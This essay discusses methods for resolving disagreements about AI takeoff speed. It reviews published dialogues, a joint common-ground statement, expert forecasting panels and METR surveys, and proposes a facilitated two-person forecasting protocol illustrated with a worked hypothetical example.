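Ines and Rolf could put their disagreement into a spreadsheet. Suppose the next doubling in the length of coding tasks AI can complete takes four months. Ines thinks each doubling after that will take 15% less time than the one before, because AI will speed up the research. Rolf thinks each will take 5% longer, because experiments will need more and more chips.

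| | Ines | Rolf |
|---|---|---|
| Change in doubling time | −15% | +5% |
| Time to a tenfold increase | 11 months | 14 months |
| Time to ten doublings | 21 months | 50 months |

One cell accounts for a difference of more than two years. It also gives them a question they can settle within a year, which is whether the length grows tenfold in 12 months. The spreadsheet leaves out how quickly companies adopt AI, which was the larger part of their disagreement. If they forget that, they may agree on the model and wrongly think they agree about takeoff.

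### A short exchange in a magazine

People can find good tests in a much shorter conversation. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), published in the magazine *Asterisk*, is a discussion between Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who thinks AI will spread about as gradually as earlier technologies. He argues that AI has to learn many tasks by doing them inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences, and that this limits how fast it can advance.

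Cotra spent much of the conversation proposing observations and asking Narayanan whether they would change his mind. He said that several would:

- An AI that learns in games and simulations and then does well at open-ended real tasks.
- An agent that shops or plans a wedding reliably, even if it's too slow and expensive to sell.
- A general personal assistant that works well enough for him to want it, arriving within a year or two.
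- Evidence from inside AI companies that staff are letting AI make broad decisions, manage teams and spend significant money.

The last of these would be the most relevant to takeoff. Cotra's main fear is that companies will use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, so the rest of the world will see little until very late. Narayanan replied that slow takeoff was central to his thinking and that the effects outside the companies would be gradual whatever happened inside them. They agreed that this was a key disagreement, and that companies should have to show outsiders how they use AI internally because this would reveal which of them was right. METR's 2026 investigations inside the companies are a partial version of this.

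Cotra got this far because she kept asking about one observation at a time. But Narayanan didn't do the same to her, and she named far fewer things that would make her less worried. Neither gave a probability, so the list can't be scored. Narayanan partly rejects that kind of scoring because he thinks yes-or-no forecasting questions are too narrow to test a whole worldview. He would rather gather many indicators and let people judge which view fits them better. An organiser could do both by scoring a few questions and asking an outside panel to judge the rest.

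The exchange is also short enough to read in one sitting, and long formats have trouble keeping an audience. Epoch AI released a four-hour conversation between Erdil, who expected transformative AI in 30–35 years or more, and his colleague Matthew Barnett, who expected it in 10–15. The person who posted *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* admitted to not having listened to the conversation.

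### A joint statement of common ground

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, the same month the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", and the two groups soon began to argue. The AI Futures Project's "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" lists three debates between them and disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

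In July 2025 Kapoor, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of "AI 2027", attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same problem in 2021, and their discussion achieved little. Carlini responded to the workshop's result by drafting a list of agreements, which Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote until each was satisfied.

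Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published that November, listed eleven points of agreement. Both groups agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can do at least as well, faster and more cheaply. They agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

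For a policymaker, this may be more useful than any of the debates, because people who disagree strongly about 2035 signed the same advice about what to do now. They acknowledged that it hadn't brought their main views any closer. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected AI research to run into limits in the outside world, while the others still expected research to accelerate rapidly once AI automated it.

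The agreement on the near future was soon out of date. In the statement, all six expected that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though the "AI 2027" authors agreed only barely, with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. All six had also agreed that AI would speed up research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". According to METR's November 2026 estimate, progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, which would count as dramatic under the company's own policy. Nobody can say whether this contradicts the statement, because the statement didn't put a number on "dramatically".

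In a comment under the statement, a reader asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The authors had promised to work together on measures that would distinguish between their two futures. In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and fifteen others launched CRUX, a project that gives AI agents long, messy real-world tasks, such as publishing an iPhone app, and studies the results. But Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists no "AI 2027" author among the seventeen, so CRUX doesn't seem to be the promised joint work.

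### Panels that come back to the same questions

An organiser who wants to track opinion over time and doesn't need participants to talk to each other can use a panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of AI experts, economists, superforecasters and the public. The institute planned to run the panel for three years (*Introducing LEAP*) and had reached the tenth wave when it published *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

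The panel's forecasts can be publicly checked against what happens. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late 2025 survey about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030, so the institute can now look at what the more accurate forecasters think about other questions.

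Panels are worse at explaining disagreement. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for the growth of data centres and company values, but some thought this was a bubble and others thought AI agents would soon earn back the investment. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore expect opposite takeoffs. Wording is also a risk. The institute corrected its launch report after readers found that it had misdescribed a question in which panellists predicted one another's judgements.

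Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave of a panel survey, in 2026, when panellists re-answered a question from the first wave for the first time. Repeating a question shows how the group's opinion changes but not why, and the panellists aren't trying to persuade each other.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) is a smaller survey more closely related to takeoff. In it, eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, if AI achieved certain hypothetical test results. Two people who disagree about takeoff could answer the same conditional questions and compare their answers before AI achieves any of the results.

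### Takeoff discussions in 2026

Much of the discussion of takeoff in 2026 has been one-sided. Lifland explained his forecasts to an interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), and Christiano did the same with Patel. Predd, Baker and colleagues try to turn polarised arguments into shared strategies in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), but they are analysts at the research organisation RAND, not opponents in the dispute. No one seems to have published a moderated dialogue between opponents about takeoff with their credences recorded before and after.

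Larsen thinks the subject itself is partly to blame. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, he lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts he'd like people to rely on less because they are so unclear. He thinks debates would go better if people first discussed the concepts each side uses and what those concepts leave out. A new dialogue should therefore begin with a claim about a specific quantity instead of the word "fast".

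### A protocol for two people

The procedure below combines the parts that worked elsewhere, but nobody has tested the combination. Each participant spends about 13 hours on it, spread over a month and a review a year later, and the facilitator spends about 16.

1. Each person privately sends the facilitator a credence in one precisely worded claim. Each then writes out how they expect the next five years to go, with dates. (3 hours each)
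2. Each writes the other's case in about 300 words, and the other person corrects it until they would sign it themselves. (2 hours)
3. The facilitator holds two 90-minute sessions a few days apart. The pair look for the earliest date at which their scenarios differ, then list the considerations behind the difference and discuss the weightiest ones first. (3 hours)
4. They draft about eight questions that will have answers within a year and keep three to five. Each person gives a probability for every question and says what their credence in the main claim would be after each answer. They also imagine the unwelcome answer and write their excuse for it. The facilitator uses these numbers to calculate each question's value of discrimination, or VOD. (2 hours)
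5. They write a joint statement of one or two pages, with new credences. (2 hours)
6. On a date they fix now, they meet again, record the answers and publish their new credences. Then they choose the next year's questions. (1 hour)

Both people have to trust the facilitator, who shouldn't have a public position on takeoff. The arbiters in the adversarial collaboration survey said they had sometimes paused a heated meeting or moved the two sides into separate email threads, and often had to chase busy people to meet deadlines. The two people don't have to pretend to agree in their joint statement. Kahneman told Big Think that collaborators can write up their results "in two voices", so that neither commits to the other's interpretation.

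Suppose Ines and Rolf start on 7 December 2026 and keep their earlier claim, H: when an AI first outperforms human experts at nearly all intellectual work, world output will not yet have doubled over any four-year period. Ines gives it a 73% probability and Rolf gives it 17%.

Ines drafts Rolf's case and writes that he believes AI can't improve its own algorithms. Rolf crosses this out and writes that it can, but only as fast as it gets chips for experiments. Rolf drafts Ines's case and writes that she expects companies to keep AI secret. She changes this to companies selling AI while regulation and old habits limit its use. Their scenarios first differ in 2027, in how quickly AI research accelerates and how quickly sales follow. After both sessions, their credences in H are unchanged.

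They keep three questions, all due on 15 December 2027:

- **Task length:** METR's estimate of the length of task that the best public model can complete is at least ten times its December 2026 value.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at least three times as much in the third quarter of 2027 as they did in the third quarter of 2026.
- **Research speed:** METR or a similar group reports that AI has made one company's research at least three times faster while its computing power for research less than doubled.

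| Question | Ines: chance of yes | Ines: H if yes / no | Rolf: chance of yes | Rolf: H if yes / no | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 65% | 77% / 66% | 25% | 26% / 14% | 16% |
| Revenue | 20% | 60% / 76% | 50% | 12% / 22% | 13% |
| Research speed | 40% | 80% / 68% | 8% | 32% / 16% | 14% |

Ines and Rolf drop a question about whether an AI assistant will book flights reliably, because both give it about 40% and neither would move by more than a point or two. The scores in the table are well above the 5% of the best question in the 2023 study, mainly because they disagree strongly about the answers. A real pair whose questions all score 2% should look for better ones before going on.

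If the answer on task length is "no", Ines's excuse would be that METR's tests might have become too easy to measure the best models. They accept that this could happen and agree to cancel the question if METR says it has. If the answer on research speed is "yes", Rolf's excuse would be that the company might have borrowed ideas from rivals with more chips. He decides he would still change his estimate, but by less than he first wrote, and revises his figure to 32%.

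In their joint statement, they agree that AI is already speeding up AI research and that companies should publish by how much. Each adds a paragraph on why they still disagree about H.

Suppose that in December 2027 the answer on task length is yes and the other two are no. If the three answers were independent, Ines's numbers would take her to 76% and Rolf's would take him to 31%. The gap would have shrunk from 56 points to about 45, or from 3.7 bits to 2.8. The answers aren't independent, since task length and research speed are closely related, so the facilitator treats these figures as a starting point and asks both people for their actual credences. If Rolf says 20%, he has to write down which answer he now gives less weight and why, and readers can check whether he had thought of that reason a year earlier.
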